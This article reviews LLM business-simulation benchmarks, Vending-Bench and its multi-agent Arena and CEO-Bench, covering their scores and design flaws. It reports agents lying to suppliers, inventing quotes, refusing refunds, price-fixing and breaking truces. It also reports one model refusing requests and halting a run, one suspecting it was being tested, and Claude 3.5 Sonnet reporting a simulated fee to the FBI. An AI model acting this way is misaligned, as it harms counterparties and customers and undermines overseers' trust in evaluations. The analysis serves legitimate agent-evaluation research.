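Adding this one instruction reversed the earlier trend among the latest models. Newer models now tended to score higher than older ones, although the average score was considerably lower. Allen and McDonald suggest that the latest models follow instructions more rigidly and literally, which can hurt them when the task is vague. The lighter models' collapse doesn't fit that explanation well, since they were the ones that took the new goal too far, and the researchers note that these models were more sensitive to the prompt. Neither group found the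 balance between the two products that the instruction asked for.

The instruction may also have misled the models. It set the deadline at the end of year 10, while the game gives the manager at most eight years. If a model counted ten years from its first decision, it would have planned for two years of supercapacitor sales that never came, and so had reason to accept bigger losses early on. A rerun with the right deadline, and another that told the models how the score worked, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from poor decisions and how much from unclear goals.

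### A game with one future

In Back Bay Battery, the supercapacitor can always succeed if the manager funds it properly, though many promising technologies outside the classroom never do. GPT-5's reasons for holding back were long delays and a poor fit with what customers wanted. Those would have been good reasons in a market where the new product was going to fail. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) makes a related objection that simulations like this one test performance against known payoffs rather than foresight about uncertain outcomes.

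The model does not know those payoffs when it plays, so the game still tests its decisions under uncertainty. But a single simulated future is not enough to distinguish a manager who read the market correctly from one who puts a little money into every new technology out of habit, because both would do well in this one. Telling them apart would take several versions of the company that look alike at the start, including some in which the supercapacitor never passes its threshold or the AGM slump never comes. A good strategist would begin cautiously in all of them and change course as research results and market news came in. Allen and McDonald recommend building such sets of scenarios and varying the details between versions, which would also make memorised solutions less useful.

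Csaszar and colleagues add that the battery maker has no live competitors, and that its manager never deals with politics, ethical questions or stakeholders whose interests change. They propose supplementing simulations with tests on real business decisions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so that the answers cannot be in the training data.

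## A vending machine over one simulated year

In Vending-Bench, a series of tests from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, an agent runs a single vending machine. It takes thousands of small steps and bargains with suppliers by email, whereas the battery maker's manager makes one set of decisions a year and never deals with anyone. Andon Labs released the first version in February 2025 and a harder one, Vending-Bench 2, that November. In a third version, the Arena, several agents run competing machines. By late 2026 the best models could turn $500 into more than $15,000 in a simulated year, but some of them lied to suppliers, refused refunds and fixed prices with rivals.

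### The first version

Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, designed *Vending-Bench* around a job in which every step is easy but keeping it up for months is hard. They call the ability to sustain this work "long-term coherence", and suspected that models that did well on short tasks were not yet working as digital colleagues because they lacked it. They also wanted to know how well models can acquire money, because many scenarios in which an AI system does serious harm require it to do that first.

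The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a machine with twelve slots. It searches the web for wholesalers, emails them and places orders, and the goods reach its storage room a few days later. A second agent, standing in for a human worker or a robot, fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash on the first agent's instructions. Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

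GPT-4o writes the suppliers' emails, drawing on facts from the web about real wholesalers, so an agent can talk a supplier into a better price. A formula determines how much customers buy, so the agent cannot persuade them to buy more. For each product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales react to a change in price. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, the season, the weather and the choice of products in the machine, and adds some random noise.

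Each model played five times. For comparison, one person with no knowledge of the game played for five hours, using the same tools through a chat window. The score was net worth, calculated as cash plus the wholesale value of unsold goods.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
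| One person | $844 | (one run only) | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The person's game covered only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's longest lasted 222, so o3-mini's lead of $63 does not show that it was the better manager. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead is much larger, but its net worth did not grow in two of its five runs, and in one it sold nothing. One human game cannot show how much people's results vary. The player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played, which is plausible but untested.

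Sonnet's lead also depends on counting unsold goods. Measured by cash alone, Sonnet and the person did about equally well. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In Sonnet's highest-scoring run, it kept ordering more goods when the machine ran low, although it already had plenty in storage.

### How small mistakes ended whole runs

Most of the failed runs began with the same misunderstanding. A supplier emailed an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent told its helper to fill the machine. The goods only arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong and from then on worked on the imagined problem.

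In Sonnet's shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, the agent made a second mistake. It treated ten days without sales as the end of the game, but the actual rule was ten days without paying the fee. The agent announced that it was closing the business, which the simulation does not allow. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cyber financial crime. It then answered every reminder to continue by replying that the business no longer existed. It still had $476 of its original $500.

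Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier legal threats every day, shortening its deadline from thirty days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools without using them. Agents rarely recovered, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did. After giving up and producing hundreds of useless messages, it noticed the date on an old delivery email, had the machine filled and started selling again.

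Limited memory does not seem to explain why the agents' sales stopped. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, although it could also keep notes. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after this window had filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the window filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini different amounts of memory, and it did worse with more. Nine averages and one small model are limited evidence, but they fit the transcripts, in which the agent could often see the decisive email and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

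Removing the daily fee did not help GPT-4o mini either. Without the fee, it tended to keep waiting for the next day.

### A full year with harder suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but replaces the message limit with a full year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and several new problems to deal with:

- Some suppliers quote absurd prices or promise one thing and deliver another.
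- Honest suppliers also try to get as much as they can, so the agent has to negotiate.
- Deliveries run late, and a reliable supplier can go out of business.
- Customers write in at any time to demand refunds.

The score is now the bank balance on the last day. Unsold goods don't count, so Sonnet's full storage room would no longer help it, and a good manager lets stock run down as the year ends. Doing nothing is a poor strategy here because the $500 covers the fee for only 250 days, and the game ends soon after the money runs out.

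According to Andon Labs, the best models have two things in common. They keep working at a steady rate all year, and they buy cheaply, either by bargaining hard or by finding better suppliers. A simplified version of the first test's customer formula shows why the buying price matters so much. Suppose customers buy six cans of soda a day at the normal price of $2, and a price 10 percent higher reduces sales by 15 percent:

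$$\text{cans sold per day} = 6 \times \left(1 - 1.5 \times \frac{\text{price} - 2}{2}\right)$$

| Selling price | Cans sold per day | Daily profit if a can costs $1.00 | Daily profit if a can costs $1.40 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $2.00 | 6.00 | $6.00 | $3.60 |
| $2.20 | 5.10 | $6.12 | $4.08 |
| $2.50 | 3.75 | $5.63 | $4.13 |

An agent that pays its supplier $1.00 earns a similar profit at any of these selling prices. If it pays $1.40, it cannot earn much more than $4.20 a day whatever it charges, so careful pricing does not make up for a bad supplier.

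### From $5,478 to $16,484

The highest average score has roughly tripled in a year. Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead in February 2026 with just over $8,000, which Futurism compared with Gemini 3 Pro's earlier score of just under $5,500. The next three leaders are listed on Andon Labs' leaderboard. The newest leader is reported in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese article on the ranking in mid-November.

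| Leading model | When | Average final balance |
|---|---|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The leaderboard averages five runs per model, and Opus 5's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 is well within the margin of error for Opus 5's average, about $2,100 either way. GPT-6 Astra's lead over both is much harder to attribute to chance.

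Newer models from the same company have often done worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs for each model, with Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235, almost $2,000 below Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, with $9,628. According to 新智元, it ordered in quantities too small for wholesale prices, bargained poorly and paid 40 percent more for the same goods. It also suspected that the business was a test, though Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to its caution. Grok models, by contrast, improved steadily, from an average of $35 for Grok 4.3 to $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

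*AutoVend* (2026), a later test of vending operations across several sites, points out that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Opus models, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that it fell for scam suppliers. Both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.2 lost money, Opus because it was too trusting and Fable because it was too suspicious.

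The balance also leaves out the cost of running the model. For the simulated year, OpenAI's fees are $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Sol earns $14,428 before fees, $1,087 less than Astra, but after fees the gap is only $381. For a business this small, Sol is nearly as good a choice, and the weaker models may cost more to run than they earn.

### What a good manager could earn

Andon Labs also estimated how much a good strategy could make, and arrived at $206 a day for 302 days:

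$$\$206 \times 302 = \$62{,}212$$

Adding the starting $500 brings this close to the published figure of about $63,000. The estimate includes no profit for 63 days of the year, presumably to allow time for finding suppliers and learning what sells. Spread over the other 302 days, Gemini 4 Carbon's gain is about $53 a day, roughly a quarter of the estimated daily profit.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the $63,000 as what a strong human strategy could reach and concludes that the best models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. That conclusion goes too far, because the figure was calculated rather than achieved in an actual run. The only person in the original paper's comparison made $344 in 67 days, in an easier version. Someone who designed the simulation also knows which products sell, how customers react to prices and how much suppliers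 will lower their prices, while a player has to discover all of this.

The $63,000 estimate depends almost entirely on the daily profit. Another 63 days of preparation would lower the total by only about $13,000, but if a realistic manager could make just $100 a day, the total would be about $30,700. Having a few experienced shopkeepers play the full year would give better evidence than this calculation, as would running a script with fixed rules, like the one that beat every model in *KiranaBench*. For now, the estimate is good evidence that the simulation leaves room for improvement, but weak evidence that people would do better.

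Andon Labs' trend line, drawn through the record scores up to September, rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the leading score would take more than four and a half years from November 2026 to reach $63,000. The line is weak evidence of how fast scores will rise in future, and a model that found a much better strategy could reach that figure quickly.

### Rival machines at one location

In the Arena, each agent runs its own machine at the same location and is scored separately. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. Competition lowers every agent's earnings. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran alone, but TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports only about $7,000 for it in the July 2026 Arena round. GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third with about $3,200.

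The agents knew their rivals were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. They could also report problems to a management address. Management never intervened, but according to the Ukrainian news article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), every report received a reply saying that management might or might not act on it.

The same article describes a deal over bottled drinks, which each agent was buying for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it lowered its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, reasoning that undercutting was competition, not fraud. Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, and Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be penalized.

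A one-cent price difference matters because customers can switch machines. Suppose each of the three machines sells ten bottles a day at $2.15, for a daily profit of $6.50. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and all the customers move to it, it sells 30 bottles and makes $19.20 that day. Once the others match that price, each machine sells ten bottles a day again and makes $6.40. The agent that broke the deal has gained $12.70 and lost almost nothing, unless its rivals retaliate. If they start a price war at $1.70, each machine makes $2 a day, and three days of that wipe out the gain. An agreement therefore lasts only while the agents take future sales into account, and near the end of the year they have little reason to keep it.

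Opus 5 played this way too. Andon Labs found that it proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements, but later proposed price floors and dividing up the products. It also invented quotes from competing suppliers and paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games. Days earlier, TechFeed points out, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

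These results do not directly contradict each other, because a model can deceive people less often on average, across many kinds of task, and still do so regularly when it has a profit target and a rival. But a low general rate of deception does not guarantee that a model will rarely deceive people when it runs a business.

### How much the instruction explains

The simulation encourages this behaviour. Under its instructions, the agent's primary goal is to "maximize profits and your bank account balance" over one year, and it will be "judged solely" on that balance at the end. It therefore ends with more money if it refuses refunds or wins discounts with false claims. In its review of the year, quoted by the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 listed refusing refunds among its successes because this had "saved hundreds of dollars".

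The instruction explains why a model might misbehave much better than it explains which models do. All the models in the next table had the same goal, but Andon Labs found that they behaved quite differently. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so ordinary memory errors don't count.

| Model | Average balance alone | Conduct |
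|---|---:|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods that nobody had charged it for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes; proposed or joined price-fixing in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |
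| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time. Yet in one run it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it had really paid. It followed one rule strictly and ignored another under the same instruction, which points to its training. That training may have covered cartels more thoroughly than everyday bluffing.

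The history of the Claude models supports this, since their behavior changed from one model to the next in ways that an unchanged instruction cannot explain. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 lied and withheld refunds. Andon Labs found no such deception in Opus 4.8, although it still fixed prices occasionally. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the deception had returned. Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competitor to push down the price, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies to dictate the rival's prices. In an Arena game against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to suggest price-fixing.

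Dishonesty also does not appear to be necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest balance of any model in November without telling a lie. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) calls its tactics clean, relaying a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had an interest in that comparison, but Andon Labs describes GPT-5.5 similarly. Opus 4.8 earned less than its more deceptive predecessors, but its trust in scam suppliers explains this more simply than its honesty does.

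The wording still matters. In the battery simulation, adding one sentence changed the ranking of the models. Andon Labs could rerun the Arena with an instruction to obey the law and treat customers fairly, and then with managers who investigate the complaints sent to them and fine offenders. If the misconduct disappeared, a company could prevent much of it with clear rules and real supervision, but if it continued, the problem would be in the model itself. A human manager told to maximise the bank balance would normally understand that fraud is not allowed, and a model fit to run a business should not need to be told either. An agent that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently from one that thinks real people will lose money.

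### Suppliers who reward empty promises

Chen and colleagues, who built the Princeton start-up test, object that a supplier played by a language model can reward empty promises. The agent makes a claim in an email, and the supplier model writes a plausible and often friendly reply. If that reply includes a discount, the agent profits from being persuasive, even if a real wholesaler would have refused.

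Andon Labs' own results include good examples of this. Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer, ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". But it had been buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. According to Claude World, the claim won a 40 percent price cut. A real supplier could have checked its sales records, and would probably have tied such a large discount to orders the customer had actually placed.

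Opus 5.5's bluff is less clear-cut. On day 6 of one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to get its supplier down to $1.00. It told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the price. Real buyers bluff like this too, and sometimes it works. But a real seller knows its costs and refuses a price that loses money, while a simulated supplier does so only if its program or instructions set a firm limit.

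Andon Labs has made the suppliers harder to deal with since the first version. Even honest suppliers now try to get as much as they can from the agent, and some try to cheat it, so agreeing with everyone is a losing strategy. The customers are another safeguard, because an agent that charges too much will lose sales whatever it writes in its emails. Reassuringly, GPT-6 Astra reached the top of the table without making false claims.

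The objection still stands, because an agent can sincerely offer to order more next month and then not do it. That agent gets the same discount as one that keeps its word, unless the supplier remembers and raises the price. The size of these discounts can also depend on which model plays the supplier, so replacing that model could change the ranking even if the agents behaved the same way. Andon Labs could measure the effect by rerunning the year with suppliers that follow fixed rules and give discounts only for past orders. If the ranking stayed much the same, the objection would matter little for comparing models, though the discounts could still be making every balance too high.

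## A software start-up over 500 days

Chen and colleagues gave their simulated customers fixed rules for buying, bargaining and cancelling, which avoided the problem of suppliers who reward empty promises. In their test, CEO-Bench, an agent runs NovaMind, an invented start-up that sells subscriptions to AI software, and the score is the cash in the bank after 500 days. In the first results, from June 2026, three models beat a simple set of fixed rules for running the company. After the researchers revised the results in July, every model scored below those rules. Claude Fable 5 came closest, with $12.6 million in its best run, compared with $15.76 million for the rules.

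### The company and its customers

NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. Its market has 26 customer groups, some made up of individuals and others of businesses that buy many user accounts, or "seats", at once. The agent must pay for market research to discover some of the groups. Customers in the same group have similar budgets and expectations, but the simulator draws each customer's values separately, and these values drift as the market changes.

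The agent can't see any of these values, including how satisfied a customer is or how much they would pay. It has to infer them from payments, cancellations and support tickets in the company's 19 database tables, from simulated social media posts, and from economic figures that arrive late. Its 34 tools let it take specific actions, such as giving one customer a discount or advertising to one group through one channel. Chen and colleagues want to measure what they call "steering intelligence", the ability to steer an organisation towards long-term goals.

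The company's cash changes each day according to a simple sum:

$$B_{t+1} = B_t + S_t + A_t - K_t$$

$B_t$ is the cash on day $t$, $S_t$ is what subscribers pay that day, $A_t$ is income from adverts shown inside the product, and $K_t$ is the company's total spending on servers, the computing that customers use, support, product development, research and advertising. The agent can't raise money from investors, so if it spends heavily on growth, it has to survive on the original million until enough customers pay.

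A customer accepts a plan only if it passes two tests. The price $C$ must be within the customer's budget $c$, and the quality $Q$ that the customer experiences must be at least what they require at that price:

$$C \le c \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q \ge Q_{\text{req}}(C)$$

The required quality rises with the price. If more than one plan passes, the customer picks the one whose quality most exceeds the level required at its price. The next table shows this for an invented customer with a budget of $30 a month.

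| Plan | Monthly price | Quality experienced | Quality required | Quality to spare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $12 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B | $25 | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| C | $55 | 90 | Over budget | — |

This customer chooses plan A. Suppose a competitor then launches a better product, and the customer's requirements rise by 7 points. Plan A still passes, with 3 points to spare. If overloaded servers also lower the quality of every plan by 5 points, no plan passes, and the customer cancels at the next billing date. The agent sees only the cancellation and has to work out whether the competitor, the servers or the price caused it.

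Business customers follow the same logic but negotiate. Each will pay up to a limit set by the product's quality, but starts by offering less. If the limit is $50 a seat, the customer might offer $30, then $40, then $45. Accepting the first offer would give up $20 a seat, but the customer stops replying after a set number of rounds, so an agent that holds out too long loses the deal. Flattery and false claims do not change the limit. Social media is a partial exception to the fixed rules, because the simulator judges how each group reacts to the agent's posts, and a good reaction brings in more customers.

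### From an advert to cash

Advertising to a single group shows why spending pays back late. The number of new prospective customers to expect each day is roughly

$$\text{prospects} = m \times (\text{advertising spending} \times \text{channel yield} + \text{referrals})$$

Here $m$ combines the company's reputation in the group with the season, the economy, the room left in the market and a few other conditions. The channel yield is the number of prospects each dollar brings. It differs for every pairing of channel and group, and the agent has to estimate it from past campaigns. The actual number of prospects varies randomly around the expected number.

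Suppose the agent spends $10,000 on a campaign that wins 300 subscribers. Each pays $12 on joining and every 30 days after that. The company spends $2 of each payment on serving the subscriber and keeps the other $10. The campaign's profit or loss depends on how many subscribers renew.

| Day | Subscribers if 90% renew | Total gain or loss | Subscribers if 60% renew | Total gain or loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
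| 0 | 300 | −$7,000 | 300 | −$7,000 |
| 30 | 270 | −$4,300 | 180 | −$5,200 |
| 60 | 243 | −$1,870 | 108 | −$4,120 |
| 90 | 219 | $320 | 65 | −$3,470 |
| 120 | 197 | $2,290 | 39 | −$3,080 |

The campaign recovers its cost after three months if renewals are good, but never does if they are poor, because the payments would then total only about $7,500 even if the company ran forever. On day 30 the two versions differ by only $900, though the agent could already see the difference in cancellations. The campaign may itself cause poor renewals if the new customers overload the servers.

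The choice of channel matters just as much. If the agent picked one with half the yield, it would win 150 subscribers for the same $10,000 and, even at 90 percent renewal, would not recover the money until day 300. Because the simulation ends on day 500, a campaign that needs 90 days to pay back lowers the final score if the agent launches it after about day 410. A good manager of this company therefore eventually stops advertising and collects the remaining revenue from existing customers.

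GPT-5.5's best run in the June results followed this pattern on a larger scale. Its cash fell from $1 million to about $430,000 in the first 30 days as it paid for development, servers and advertising, and later grew to $21.3 million. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the same model's balance in Vending-Bench 2, which rose fairly steadily. An agent that treated a falling balance as proof of a bad plan would harm NovaMind much more than a vending machine business.

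### Two sets of results

The next table shows each model's best score from three runs, which favours erratic models over steady ones. The June figures for the top models appeared in The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, which reported on fourteen models.

| Player | June 2026 | Revised, July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.6 million |
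| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.4 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | — | $11.3 million |
| Fixed rules | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |
| Estimated ceiling | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion |

In July, only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than their starting $1 million. GPT-5.5, which ranked third in June, was no longer among them.

Nobody subscribes to NovaMind without advertising, so an idle agent would finish with its starting $1 million, less any fixed costs. Most of the models would therefore have done as well or better by doing nothing. The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.7, which survived all three of its June runs by cutting costs whenever something went wrong, but never finished with more than $390,000.

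Chen and colleagues list bankruptcies for ten of the June models, and 20 of those models' 30 runs ended that way. GLM 5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 went bankrupt every time, Grok 4.20 after an average of 28 days. Even GPT-5.5, which could reach $21.3 million, failed in two runs out of three, so an owner could not count on that result. In July, most models still usually went bankrupt.

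### Why the scores fell

The revision came with no list of changes, so the reason for the lower scores is uncertain, but chance could explain part of the drop. In June, Chen and colleagues noted that only Fable 5 had finished above $1 million more than once. Opus 4.8 made $27.8 million in one run, so it must have ended the other two with $1 million or less, no more than it started with. If none of three new runs went as well, its best score would fall sharply even if the simulation had not changed.

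Fable 5's June result was not a clean measurement of the model. One of its three runs stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two, it sometimes refused a request and Opus 4.8 answered instead, so the $47.15 million reflects the work of both models.

The fixed rules are a better clue, because they scored $15.76 million both times. A general change, such as stronger competitors or more expensive computing, should have altered their result too. But the rules use only a small part of the simulator. They never negotiate with businesses, offer discounts, post on social media or pay for market research, and they never change prices or usage limits after the first day. A change to the parts they don't use could lower the models' scores without affecting the rules' score.

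Usage limits are a plausible candidate. Chen and colleagues have published two formulas for what happens when a plan allows less use than a customer wants. One subtracts a penalty from the product's quality, and the other multiplies the quality by a factor. Suppose the quality is 80 and the plan provides a tenth of what the customer wants. If the largest possible penalty is 20 points, subtraction leaves a quality of 62, and many customers would still subscribe. Multiplying by one tenth leaves a quality of 8, which is too low for anyone to subscribe.

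Under the first formula, an agent could charge for a subscription that provides almost nothing and avoid most of the computing cost. That cost is by far the company's largest expense when it has many customers. If the June simulator used subtraction and the July one used multiplication, the revision would have closed this loophole. The fixed rules would still score the same, as long as their usage limits already covered what customers needed. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the unchanged $15.76 million better than a general increase in difficulty does.

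The researchers have released a record of every agent's actions, so someone could test whether the simulator changed by replaying Opus 4.8's best June decisions in the current version. If the company earned $27.8 million again, the difference between the June and July scores would more likely come from chance or a change in the harness. If it earned far less, the simulator must have changed. Until someone does this, the June and July scores should not appear in the same ranking, and the July scores are the better guide.

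### How the fixed rules earned $15.76 million

The winning rules are simple. The company sells three plans, at $12, $25 and $55 a month, to a single group of individual customers called S1. Each day it spends $6,000 on improving the product for that group, $200 on general improvements and, from day 20, $750 on advertising. It also spends at least $100 a day on support, and more once it has over 2,000 subscribers. Once a week it moves server capacity up or down by at most one level, aiming for about 80 percent use. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops all optional spending.

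Following the rules means spending about $124,000 on the product before any advertising, and after that eight times as much on development as on advertising. This suits a market in which customers leave if the quality isn't good enough. In the earlier campaign example, raising renewal from 60 to 90 percent turned a loss into a profit with no extra subscribers.

Chen and colleagues found these settings by trying 24 combinations: two sets of prices, two choices of customers, three levels of spending and two cash limits. All 24 ran for the full 500 days on seed 42, the same seed the models faced. The search therefore selected the rules that happened to suit that seed's sequence of competitor moves and economic swings, while the models started each run without knowledge of earlier ones. The comparison is also between the rules' best of 24 attempts and the models' best of three.

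The rules also have a second advantage. They always advertise through the most effective channel for their group, which they look up in the simulator's own table. The models have to infer the best channel from their advertising results, so the rules have a large head start.

On the other hand, the rules leave most of the company's options unused. They ignore 25 of the 26 customer groups and respond to the market only by adjusting capacity and support and making emergency cuts. Any of the models could have chosen the same prices and budgets, and would not have needed clever decisions afterwards. The result is good evidence that a modest, steady plan could make over $15 million in this simulation, but weaker evidence that a rule-based manager would beat Fable 5 in a simulation that was new to both.

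The comparison would be fairer if the researchers ran the chosen rules on several new seeds without adjusting them, and made the rules learn the best channel by spending a little on each. They could also report the scores of the other 23 combinations. If most of those earned more than $10 million, the exact settings matter little and the models look worse, but if most went bankrupt, the result depended heavily on the search for good settings. Fixed rules do not win in every simulation. They came fourth out of nine in *CEO Arena*, where several firms compete in one market.

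There is no human score for comparison. Having a few experienced founders play the simulation with the same database and tools would show whether $12.6 million is poor or respectable.

### The $2.2 billion ceiling

All these scores are tiny compared with the estimated ceiling of $2.2 billion. Fable 5's $12.6 million is about 0.6 percent of it, and the fixed rules reach 0.7 percent. But nobody has earned that much in the simulation, and the calculation describes a company that could not exist.

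Chen and colleagues started from the most that all 26 groups could pay if every possible customer joined quickly, paid the highest price they would accept and stayed for all 16 billing dates. That gives $6.69 billion, of which $4.76 billion comes from businesses. They then added the starting cash and subtracted about $2.16 billion in costs. Finally, they multiplied the result by 0.49 to allow for lost customers, slow negotiations and other friction:

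$$0.49 \times (\$6{,}690\text{ million} + \$1\text{ million} - \$2{,}164.7\text{ million}) \approx \$2{,}218\text{ million}$$

The plan behind these figures starts all ten levels of research project on the first day. Together the projects cost $9.2 million, but the company starts with $1 million. The plan also spends $40,000 a day on general development, which alone would use up the starting cash in 25 days. A real player would have to earn that money first, and by then many of the billing dates would have passed.

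The factor of 0.49 is a judgement rather than a measurement. With a factor of 0.1, the ceiling would be about $450 million, still more than 35 times Fable 5's best score. The researchers present the ceiling as a rough estimate of the room for improvement, not as the result of a strategy that anyone has shown to work. It supports the claim that the test is far from solved, but not the claim that the models achieve less than 1 percent of what a good manager could.

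Business customers account for 71 percent of the possible revenue, and the fixed-rule strategy never sells to them. A model that followed a similarly patient strategy and also negotiated competently could probably earn far more than $15.76 million.

### What the stronger models did differently

In the June runs, Chen and colleagues found that the two leading models at the time, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, put more of their advertising money into the best channel for each group than the other models did. An agent choosing at random among the five channels would put 20 percent of its money into the best one. Most models put in less than that, so they were favouring bad channels.

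The leaders also put almost 90 percent of their development spending into improvements for particular groups of customers, compared with 10 percent for Kimi K2.6 and an average of 43 percent for the remaining models. Rivals find these improvements harder to copy than general ones. When a competitor responds to NovaMind, it can raise customers' expectations by 20 to 50 percent of the general improvement that the agent has built up. If the agent has made the product 10 points better for everybody, customers may soon demand 2 to 5 points more. The fixed rules followed the same policy as the leaders, with $6,000 a day for S1 and $200 for everyone else.

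Every simulated week, the agent also had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. Over the first four weeks, when most companies were still operating, Opus 4.8 had the smallest average error. On day 77, with $1.27 million in the bank, it wrote a small simulation of its customers and ran it under scenarios from disastrous to optimistic. Its forecasts for one week ahead ranged only from $0.99 million to $1.40 million, but those for 26 weeks ahead ranged from a debt of $8.4 million to a balance of $30 million. The agent had understood that it could learn very little about whether its plan was good from the next week's results.

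GPT-5.5 used similar methods on sales. On day 133 it searched its negotiation records and found that one group of businesses had walked away in 403 of 413 cases, after offers averaging about $40 a seat for the middle plan. An agent that looked only at total revenue could have missed this pattern.

Two other measures are less convincing. The researchers judged how quickly a model reacted to a rival by how soon the word "competitor" appeared in its files, and how much it planned by how often it used the word "if". The leading models did well on both. But a model that writes longer notes will use both words more, and Bansal and colleagues found that models often diagnose a problem without changing their purchases, so writing about a rival or a plan may not change what a model does. Even forecast accuracy is an imperfect sign of skill, because an agent that spends nothing and has no customers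 can predict its cash almost perfectly.

The researchers chose Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the strong group because of their June scores, but after the revision Opus 4.8's best score fell by more than 90 percent and GPT-5.5 dropped out of the leading group. If the June scores partly reflected a loophole, the habits that seemed to produce them might too. Advertising in the right channel and improving the product for chosen groups are still plausible reasons for success, because the simulator's rules clearly reward both.

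The revised paper also describes how the leaders behaved. Fable 5 kept a fairly small group of customers and was still adjusting its strategy late in the run. Opus 4.8 tried many approaches early and built up a larger customer base, but it became passive once it had a cash reserve and had no customers left by the halfway point. Winding a company down makes sense shortly before the deadline, but an agent that does so on day 250 gives up eight monthly payments from every customer it could have kept.

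### Weaker rivals, 50 days and other harnesses

Chen and colleagues changed the simulation in three ways to see what made it hard. They first weakened the competitor, which is a formula that raises customers' expectations, not a company with its own cash. When the competitor copied less of NovaMind's progress, the task became significantly easier, and without a competitor it became much easier still. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping up with customers' rising expectations. The designers can also change the scores a lot with this one setting, so a final balance depends on how strong they made the competitor as well as on the manager's skill.

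They then cut the simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the agents about the shorter deadline. Only GPT-5.5 made money, which suggests that the length of the simulation was not the only reason the models failed. The researchers conclude that most models cannot coordinate a company's decisions even over a short period.

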